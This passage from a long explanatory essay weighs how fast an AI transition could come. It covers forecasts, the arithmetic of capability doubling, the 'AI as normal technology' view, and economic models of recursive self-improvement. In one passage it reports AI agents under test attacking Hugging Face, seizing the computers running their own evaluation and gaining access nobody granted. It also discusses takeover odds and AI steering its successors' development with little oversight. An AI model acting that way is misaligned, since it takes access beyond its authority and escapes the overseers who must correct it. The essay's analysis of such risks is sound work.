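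He set out his reasons in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026. At the second lecture, he said progress could not continue at its current pace indefinitely, but he saw no evidence of a slowdown within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). If progress since 2018 is any guide, he added, the world could have billions of AI systems by 2030 that outperform the best humans at everything. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he had raised his estimate of the probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds in two months. He warned against putting much confidence in the data behind the new figure.

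His view had shifted mainly because AI systems had done far better than he expected at research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because METR had reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic. He thinks machine learning research resembles mathematics closely enough for AI to make similar gains in it. It is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but AI companies are also putting far more effort into automating it. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarises the conclusion as a forecast of much faster gains in capability within the next year or two.

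Looking back over his predictions, Christiano said his most obvious mistake was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). In the same interview, he saw very little chance that people would make the transition "in a way that looks smooth".

That remark is compatible with his 2018 argument but makes it much less reassuring. Intermediate systems can exist at every stage and still follow each other too quickly for anyone to adjust. Christiano thinks AI could make ten years of progress in one year. At that pace, two systems that would otherwise appear four years apart would appear about five months apart. They could still lie on a continuous curve, but a government that needed a year to pass a law would experience them as one event.

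His new forecast also fits poorly with his 2018 test. World output has not come close to doubling over the past four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output during the following year, the takeoff would count as fast under that test. It would count as slow only if the economy took years to respond. Either way, AI would have gone from assisting researchers to surpassing everyone before it visibly transformed the economy, an order of events that Christiano thought less likely in 2018.

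### Definitions and dates

By late 2026, well-informed people could look at the same systems and disagree about whether the major change had already happened. Altman had said in 2025 that the takeoff was under way, and in July 2026 he told an interviewer that he had begun to think about what comes after superintelligence, which he had not done for more than a decade. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, took a middle position in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He thought the automation of AI research was unlikely to happen as a single recognisable event, and that in an important sense it had already begun. He also expected most of it to happen inside companies, where outsiders could not see it.

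Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn. One of his readers, who works with AI every day, did not recognise even the progress that Patel described. Alexander makes a similar distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He considers AI already "smart" enough, in a sense, for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. But he thinks it lacks a firm grasp of its own situation and the ability to act on its own initiative without getting confused or making things up. People could therefore disagree about whether AGI has already arrived, depending on whether they think of it as intelligence or as a competent employee.

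The choice of milestone also moves forecasts by years or decades. Alexander gives dates for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and separately estimates how long it would take before AI actually did half of them. Other dates come from a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
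|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if developers do not slow down | About one in three by November 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same milestone | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
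| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Alexander | AI doing half of knowledge-work jobs | 50% within ten years of being able to do 90% of them |

Erdil expects the milestones to arrive many years apart. By his forecast, AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Either ability would have sounded like general intelligence to many people a decade ago, yet his median for full automation is 2040. Alexander's two estimates together suggest that AI will be doing half of knowledge work sometime in the 2040s, although he gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years.

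Definitions do not account for all of the disagreement. The probabilities Kokotajlo and Erdil give for the same milestone before the same date differ by at least thirty percentage points. They disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen soon. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, denies in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

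A company can give a milestone an official date by defining the milestone in its own policy. Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, as Ball reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). If Anthropic announces that it has met the definition, the date will depend on how it worded the policy, and another company with a different policy could announce a different date.

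### How far apart the milestones lie

Suppose one person calls a system AGI when it can complete a task that takes a skilled human a week (40 hours), and another waits until it can complete a year's work (2,000 hours). The second task is 50 times as long, so the two dates are about 5.6 doublings of the time horizon apart (log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6). If the first person instead requires a month's work (about 167 hours), the gap is about 3.6 doublings.

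| Doubling time | From a one-week to a one-year task | From a one-month to a one-year task |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 40 months | 25 months |
| 4 months | 23 months | 14 months |
| 89 days | 16.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 65 days | 12 months | 8 months |
| 45 days | 8 months | 5 months |

At METR's published doubling times, going from week-long tasks to year-long tasks takes well over a year, so the two people would name dates that far apart, with several new models released in between. The dates would fall within a year of each other only if the doubling time shrank to about 65 days or the two definitions were closer together.

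METR's finding about Anthropic makes a shorter doubling time plausible. The doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the time horizon was doubling every four months in that period, it would now double every two months and grow from a week to a year in about eleven months. If it was doubling every 89 days, the same growth would take about eight months. These estimates need caution because they apply a finding about one company to a different measure, and to tasks much longer than METR can reliably test. With a speed-up of 1.3 times, which would not have surprised METR, a four-month doubling time would fall to about three months, and growth from a week to a year would take seventeen months.

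If growth kept accelerating, the later milestones would arrive closest together. In the earlier superexponential example, where each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, going from a week's work to a year's takes about fourteen months. The next fiftyfold step, from a year's work to a fifty-year career's, takes only four more months. With a constant four-month doubling time, that second step would take 23 months. The more demanding definitions of AGI might therefore be met almost together, even if the easier ones had been met well apart.

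### When steady improvement looks sudden

All of this assumes that people notice improvement at the rate at which it happens. They may not, because a system that fails slightly less often at each step can become far better at a whole task. If a task has n steps, the chance of getting each one right is r, and any mistake ruins the result, then the chance of success is

P = r^n

For a task of 500 steps, raising r, the chance of getting each step right, from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing the task from 0.7% to 61%. The chance of completing the task also jumps if the error rate falls steadily. In the table below, the error rate halves every six months.

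| Month | Errors per step | Success on a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 12 | 0.25% | 29% |
| 18 | 0.125% | 54% |
| 24 | 0.0625% | 73% |

Over the first eighteen months, reliability per step rises by less than one percentage point. Yet an employer who tried the system at the start and again at the end would see it go from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not. Steady benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that the practical effects of AI will also be steady.

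Recent results on paid work fit this pattern. In his second lecture, Christiano cited a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that uses tasks of about ten hours that clients had given to freelancers. A year earlier, AI systems had done less than 2% of them acceptably, and Infobae reports that he now put the figure at around 40%. In the simple model above, whatever the number of steps, a rise from 2% to 40% requires the error rate to fall by a factor of ln(0.02)/ln(0.4), or about 4.3, which is roughly two halvings in a year.

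The calculation shows that success can rise twentyfold without a twentyfold improvement in the underlying system, but falling error rates may not have caused this particular rise. The model leaves out real agents' ability to notice a mistake and go back, and developers may have trained their systems for this kind of work.

Christiano argued that AI brought more progress in mathematics during October 2026 than the whole previous decade had, and BetaKit reports that he called it "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. Mathematicians may well remember that month as the moment AI arrived. The progress fits Altman's prediction that systems with novel insights would appear in 2026, but not his expectation that living through such changes would feel manageable.

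AI can improve suddenly at particular kinds of work without there being a single AGI moment. A task with 5,000 steps needs an error rate per step ten times lower than one with 500 steps for the same chance of success. If the error rate halves every six months, AI can do the longer task as reliably about twenty months after the shorter one. The sudden gains in mathematics, accountancy and nursing would therefore come at different times, and each field also has different obstacles that this calculation leaves out.

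AI research could be an exception, because a sudden gain there would speed up progress in everything else. If, within a few months, AI became able to run research projects from start to finish, much as it seems to have advanced in mathematics, the error rate might then halve every few weeks instead of every six months. AI would then become able to do other kinds of computer work soon afterward, all within a short period. Christiano raised this possibility when he asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way as mathematics.

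### A point of no return without a date

Mowshowitz accepts that recursive self-improvement will not start at a precise moment, but he thinks people should keep talking about when it starts. He argues that there can be a period after which it has clearly begun, with humans less and less involved and each advance speeding up the next. He also thinks it makes sense to talk about a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. That point would be just as important if it came gradually or people failed to notice it. He lists it separately from the dates on which AI gains a particular ability, affects the physical world or is visibly in charge, since these could happen at quite different times.

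Christiano's worry about theft is an example. Suppose a company trains a very powerful model and decides not to release it until it is safe. If a foreign government steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the company has a rival with the same system and may feel unable to stop. The company would have lost the important option of stopping on the day of the theft, but nobody outside would see any change in what AI could do, and the company might learn of the theft only later.

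He told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was more like 10% than 1%. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He calls these personal judgements, and he has no quantitative model behind them.

Altman's essay replies most directly. He expects people to make plenty of mistakes, some serious, and to learn and adapt quickly. If people can correct each mistake before the next system arrives, growth has no point of no return. Ball worries instead that fear of uncontrollable self-improvement will lead governments to treat any use of AI in AI research as dangerous and to ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. He would focus on the narrower risk of AI controlling the development of its successors with little practical human oversight.

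Ball's criterion is easier to check in practice than a point of no return. An inspector could ask who approves a training run and whether that person understands it. A point of no return is defined by what people will be unable to do afterwards, and they may recognise it only when it is too late. Mowshowitz responds that people should plan without knowing the date. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

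Whether people can safely learn from mistakes depends on how bad the mistakes are. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face and took over the computers that ran their own evaluation. OpenAI recovered, but Christiano fears that humanity might not recover from a similar incident with a far more capable model. Mowshowitz suspects that many people who reject the wider warning do so because they doubt this part of it. He lists several ways such an incident could end better. For example, the AI might stop once it had its reward, or people might notice the problem while they could still reverse it.

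## The case that slow and uneven adoption makes the transition gradual

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and people's lives. By "normal" they mean comparable to transformative technologies such as electricity or the internet. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says many things have to go right before a more capable AI becomes useful across the economy.

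Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Their forecast allows for AI far more advanced than today's. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan has described systems that chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to, and that such systems would be AGI or very close to it.

### Four stages, each with its own pace

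Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" for new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for the products that developers build with them. Adoption is the decision to use a product. As more people adopt it, organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage an example, a measure and a set of limits:

| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits its speed |
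|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Capable models are often unreliable, and the last details of a product are hard |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and products must be safe |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

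Most of the evidence for rapid progress, including METR's time horizons, belongs to the first row. Suppose a new capability takes one year to develop, two to become a reliable product, five to reach most firms in an industry and fifteen to change how they work. The whole sequence would take 23 years, and it would still take about 22 if the capability were developed in a day. These figures are invented, and real stages overlap. Better AI might also shorten the later stages, and much of the dispute is about by how much.

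### Why they deny that there is a threshold

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb worked once it exploded, and it soon helped end a war. They expect AGI to be neither obvious nor immediate in its effects. When OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI, while other people saw a marginal improvement.

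They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Some define AGI by its effects, such as OpenAI's from 2018, which requires systems to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether AI meets this definition depends partly on what firms and governments let it do, so no laboratory can test for it, and people would know only after AI had spread. Others define AGI by a system's inner workings, such as whether it understands causes, but researchers struggle to observe these. The most common kind relies on test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful.

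They conclude that a company's claim to have built AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act differently. For the same reason, they doubt that a short lead in AI would give one country lasting dominance. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, a gap that matters little if putting AI to use takes decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, the range of tasks a system can solve, from power, its ability to change the world around it. A model that can plan a laboratory experiment has little power until somebody lets it order the chemicals. They think people can keep AI's power limited however capable it becomes, so they reject the idea of a critical point after which humanity could no longer stay in control.

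### What slows the later stages

Developers can learn some things only by putting a system into use. Narayanan argues that AI can no longer rely on learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million miles, a trial fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, will encounter it about five times a year, while a fleet of 10,000 will encounter it about 500 times. The developer needs the larger fleet to learn quickly, but regulators and passengers may reject it until the cars are safe. Simulation helps most with situations that engineers already know about.

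The risk of serious errors makes people cautious, for good reason. Epic, a medical software company, sells a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017 by the time an outside study found that it identified sepsis poorly. The second version is better at telling patients with sepsis from those without. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* (2026) reports that it scored 0.82 to 0.92 in a study at several hospitals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

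A tool with a score in that range can still raise mostly false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. If 20 patients in 1,000 have it, a tool that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the others raises 16 correct alerts and 147 false ones. *The Adoption Gap* describes clinicians who acknowledge AI alerts and then dismiss them. It attributes this to questions that hospitals often leave undecided, such as who is accountable for acting on an alert.

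Regulation and liability can also slow adoption, though they did little to slow the first sepsis tool, which did not need review by the US Food and Drug Administration. A firm that hands work to AI has to know who will pay for the AI's mistakes. Legal institutions can also absorb some of the time AI saves. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents faster, they may file more of them, and a judge still has to decide the case. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists a February 2026 essay they wrote with Justin Curl on why AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper.

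Faster thinking can't shorten every physical process. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly AI chose the drug. AI might choose better drugs or help researchers run more trials at once, so these waits slow medical progress but don't completely determine its pace. Narayanan and Kapoor add that society will not let AI run large experiments on people. An AI system therefore couldn't do everything a medical researcher does, however capable it was.

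### The electrification of factories

Firms often have to make other investments before they benefit from a new technology, such as redesigning processes, retraining workers and developing new products. *AI and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, discussed in Wladawsky-Berger's *AI normal technology* (2025), argued that the delay may be longer for AI than for earlier technologies because AI needs more of these investments.

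The best-known example of slow adoption is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. They took roughly two more decades to reach half. David found that electrification did not affect manufacturing productivity growth until the early 1920s, four decades after the first stations opened.

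The design of the factories explains much of the delay. One large steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts and pulleys carried the power to every machine. The World Economic Forum's *Businesses weren't ready for electricity or digitalization* (2017) describes how this system determined the layout and led to heavy walls and poor light. Many owners first used electricity within the old arrangement and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and place machines in the order of the work. Rebuilding seldom made sense while an old factory still ran well.

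Electrification alone can't show how long AI adoption will take. Krugman (2026) considers it a good comparison but gives equal weight to two others. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without a radical new technology to drive it, and the boom that information technology brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. AI also starts with an advantage that electricity lacked, since most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need to use it. The comparison is strongest on the need to reorganise work, which remains even when the equipment is in place.

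### How the unautomated part of a job sets its pace

Suppose AI makes 80% of a job ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that took 100 hours now takes 8 hours for the first part and 20 for the second. The total of 28 hours makes the whole project about 3.6 times faster. If the first part took no time at all, the project would still take 20 hours, a gain of only 5 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the overall speed-up is

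S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 17x | 20x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |
| 100% | 10x | 100x | no limit |

The table supports a gradual transition only while people keep a substantial share of the work. With AI that is 100 times faster, raising its share of the work from 50% to 80% adds less than three times the original speed, while raising it from 95% to 100% adds 83 times the original speed. If AI takes over all the work, most of the speedup would therefore come at the end, perhaps quite suddenly. For this reason, the blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability. He sees no task it could never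 learn, since companies can pay people to record themselves working and train models on the recordings.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people are "a moving target". As AI makes some tasks cheap, workers move to tasks that it can't yet do, and the slowest sectors hold back growth in the whole economy. Narayanan also doubts that AI can far surpass people at most tasks. More calculation produces better moves in chess, but he thinks writing has inherent limits, which people may already be close to, and that medical research is held back more by a lack of knowledge than by a lack of thought.

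### Why occupations would change at different times

AI's abilities are uneven even within one job. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a more competent version of o3 that plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. With the same design, it still could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it. AI can also pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

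The gap between a general ability and a useful product also differs between fields. Narayanan and Kapoor expect products that can automate most of a job's tasks to reach different occupations at vastly different times. They suspect that people therefore disagree about whether a given model is AGI, since each person has a different kind of work in mind.

An occupation may survive even if nobody can find a task that people do better than AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. He says no known advantage of radiologists over AI seems to explain this, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. So steady employment in a job is poor evidence that AI can't do its tasks.

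### The 2026 revision

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because benefits and risks come from deployment rather than development. Narayanan narrowed this claim in a July 2026 keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, where he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

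*AGI is not a milestone* had already acknowledged that self-improvement might produce unbounded speed-ups in AI methods and some sudden effects, even if wide adoption remained slow, and it called for early-warning systems. The keynote made this exception part of the main claim. The exception matters more since METR's report on Anthropic, although a faster pace is not yet a discontinuity.

### Objections and answers

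Narayanan and Kapoor make some claims about what AI will be able to do and others about what effects those abilities will have. An objection can refute one kind of claim without refuting the other.

| Claim | Concerns | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming the economy takes decades | Effects | Many industries reorganise within a few years of a new capability |
| No capability threshold brings sudden change | Effects | Widespread disruption soon after AI crosses one |
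| People can limit AI's power however capable it is | Effects | AI systems repeatedly gain access that nobody gave them |
| AI can't far surpass people at most tasks | Capability | AI far outperforms experts at work unlike chess |
| AI can't speed up AI research without limit | Capability | Progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over the research |

AI companies are their own first adopters, so slow adoption in hospitals and banks may say little about how fast AI itself improves.

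Narayanan and Kapoor answered in 2025 that AI already automated a significant part of AI research, but that other bottlenecks remained. Developers need computing power, and some abilities may require data from people or experience of the real world. In August 2026 they added that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. These limits show at most that progress can't accelerate forever, and they don't rule out a year in which AI improves ten times as fast as before. Their second answer is stronger because it concerns AI's effects. They argue that however fast AI methods improved, people would still build products and adopt them at a human pace.

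Another objection is that software spreads by copying. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild, but an AI company can offer a new model to millions of users overnight. The model might also do some of the redesign and training that firms need. Patel adds that copies of one model could learn every job in the economy and pool what they learned. In an interview quoted in *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, he said this would look almost like an intelligence explosion.

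Computer programs were easy to copy too, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that computing and the internet still took decades to spread through society. They are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will simply replace workers without careful testing and integration. Patel's mechanism also requires models that learn on the job, which Narayanan and Kapoor described in 2025 as an open research problem. If developers solve it, the history of software becomes a weaker guide to AI adoption, because earlier programs could not learn a job at one firm and then do it at another. Firms might still refuse to let a supplier share what its model had learned from them.

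Finally, AI can affect the world before most firms use it. One laboratory's model can attack computers in other countries or prove theorems that mathematicians everywhere can read. Narayanan and Kapoor use their distinction between capability and power to answer the worry about harm. They expect businesses to have strong reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, and they want regulation to reinforce those reasons.

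The Hugging Face attack is a problem for that answer, because the agents were still in testing and gained access nobody had meant to give them. Limits on AI's power work only if developers can enforce them, including before deployment. Narayanan's other recommendation, resilience, relies less on containing AI. He wants governments to strengthen the institutions that help society absorb a shock, such as a free press, and he warns that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would make shocks more sudden.

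## Whether AI that does AI research can sustain its own acceleration

A transition within months requires AI research to keep getting faster after AI takes it over. Research might instead speed up once, then slow down because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Economists have worked out the condition that separates the two outcomes, and most of the dispute is about which numbers to put into it.

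### The condition, step by step

Software efficiency is how much AI capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. When it doubles, the company can do the same work with half as many chips. As before, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple that effort to double efficiency.

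Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips.

1. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
2. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for every doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
3. Twice as many researchers do that work, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

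If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows but never stops. The table gives the length of each doubling, starting from four months.

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 4 |
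| Second | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Third | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 32 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Fifth | 64 | 4 | 1 |
| All five | 124 | 20 | 11.2 |

Progress accelerates only gradually when r is just above the threshold of 1. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, so five doublings take 16 months instead of the 20 they would take at a constant pace.

The calculation assumes that AI does every part of the research, that new models come into use without delay, and that r stays the same as software improves. All three assumptions make an explosion look easier. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, for example, Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time for one round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. The calculation also assumes that the number of chips is fixed, which makes an explosion look harder, since companies will probably keep buying more.

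To relax the first assumption, let m be the number of times research effort doubles when software efficiency doubles. The steps above used m = 1. It could be higher if better software also makes each AI researcher more capable, and it is lower while people still do much of the work. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − m) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates if r × m is above 1.

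### Forethought's estimates

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They started from historical data on how fast human effort in AI research grew and how fast software improved as a result, drawing heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and others. They then adjusted the figure to account for the computing power that experiments need and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous.

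They give a 60% chance that r is above 1 at the start. That probability follows almost directly from the range they chose, because they spread their uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale and 58% of the range lies above 1. If they had chosen 0.3 to 2.7, which is just as wide on that scale, the figure would have been 45%.

The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It draws thousands of combinations of values from three main ranges.

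| Parameter | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Historical data, with adjustments |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | Comparison with human learning, and guesswork |

The research workforce grows 900-fold, but the median estimate of the speed-up is only 8-fold because its members duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. That estimate is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who thought such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress by between 2 and 20 times. The geometric mean of their answers was 5 times, which implies 10 times for software alone if software accounts for half of all progress. When the same researchers estimated each source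 of speed-up separately, their answers implied a speed-up of 28 times.

As software nears its limits, the simulation lowers r until progress stops. Davidson and Houlden think AI could become about 10,000 times more efficient at learning before it matched people, and then guess how much further it could improve. They call this the largest uncertainty in the model.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
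|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and this acceleration would start from a system that already matched top experts in AI research. Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance that progress would be faster than in the median forecast behind AI 2027, and they consider their results more conservative than Bostrom's transitions of days or weeks. Their estimate is still far higher than that of Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubted in 2025 that an explosion would improve software more than tenfold.

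The 60% chance of three years' progress in one year depends on the initial speed-up at least as much as on r. It requires six years of software progress, because chips stay fixed and software supplied only half of past progress. A company that began with a speed-up of 8 and held that pace would achieve this without accelerating further. About 60% of the speed-ups in the chosen range exceed 6, the minimum needed at a constant pace. Three years' progress in one year could therefore happen even if r is close to 1 and software progress doesn't accelerate further.

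A percentage calculated from guesses is itself a guess, and Davidson and Houlden list "garbage in, garbage out" among the model's limitations. They still draw the rough conclusion that, over one year, AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a new kind of AI. They reached the same conclusion with two other versions of the model, one in which developers retrain each system from scratch and one in which AI takes over research gradually. Those versions share most of the original's inputs, so they test the model's structure more than the guesses.

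### Whether AI labour can replace chips

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If AI adds many more researchers while the number of chips stays the same, the extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one input can easily replace another. A standard formula for research effort R, with labour L and chips K equally important at the start, is

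R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

With K fixed at 1, more labour raises research effort by these factors:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 | no limit |

Below 1, chips eventually set a ceiling, and r falls towards zero as the company approaches it. Davidson and Houlden assume a value of exactly 1, so adding labour always helps. The row for 0.8 shows why a large early speed-up would not prove that acceleration can continue. A 900-fold workforce would make research about eight times as productive, close to their median speed-up, but no amount of further labour could double it again.

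Some evidence suggests that chips would tightly limit the acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. But if OpenAI had plenty of chips and few researchers, it may have had little reason to economise, and the experiments may not have needed that much computing power.

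Gundlach and others found in 2025 that better algorithms improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. If a new method helps only at a larger scale, a company with fixed chips can't fully use it, however many AI researchers it has. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the gap may instead exist because researchers expected ever more chips and so looked for methods that suit large models. With fixed chips, they might look for and find different methods.

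Other evidence suggests that researchers could adapt. When the AI 2027 forecasters asked AI researchers what would happen if they had a tenth of their computing power, the researchers expected their progress to slow by only 40%. They could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. But these are opinions about a situation the researchers have not faced, and losing nine-tenths of their chips would be a milder change than sharing them among 900 times as many colleagues.

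In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how easily labour and computing power can substitute for each other, using data on how AI companies changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. Their findings were inconclusive. The main uncertainty, which Chan and colleagues left open, is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, they can run more tests on the same chips as software becomes more efficient.

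### An economic model of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists at METR and several universities, avoid assuming a particular value for substitution. Their basic model has two production functions, which are formulas for what comes out when certain inputs go in:

dA/dt = f(L, C, A)

C = g(A, T)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which corresponds to software efficiency above, L is human research labour, C is AI capability, and T is the computing power used for training. People and AI together improve the algorithms, and better algorithms make the AI more capable, which in turn helps it improve the algorithms further.

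They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Holding human labour and training compute fixed, progress in algorithms accelerates if

a + b × c > 1

Here, a is the effect of existing efficiency on new improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on new improvements, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. The sum is the percentage rise in new improvements when efficiency rises by 1%. If that rise exceeds 1%, new improvements grow faster than efficiency, so efficiency's growth rate goes up.

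In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, so those industries have needed ever more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. If a were 0.3 in AI, the loop through capability (b × c) would have to exceed 0.7 for progress to keep accelerating. Fully automating AI research would raise b, but not necessarily by enough. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

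#### Bottlenecks

An extended version of the model adds chips for experiments, chips for running AI researchers, and data. The condition keeps the same form, but b can fall as one of these inputs runs short, so an acceleration might begin and later stop.

AI may also help with only some parts of building a model. Suppose two processes use equal amounts of computing power. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, overall efficiency only about doubles. After that spurt, progress would stop unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If low-level code already runs a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, better code can at most double that speed.

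Acceleration could also be limited to the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, without extending to the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI could get better and better at optimising code while its judgement in business or medicine improved at the old rate. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narrow gains could still lead to broader ones, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn efficiently on the job.

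#### Reinvestment

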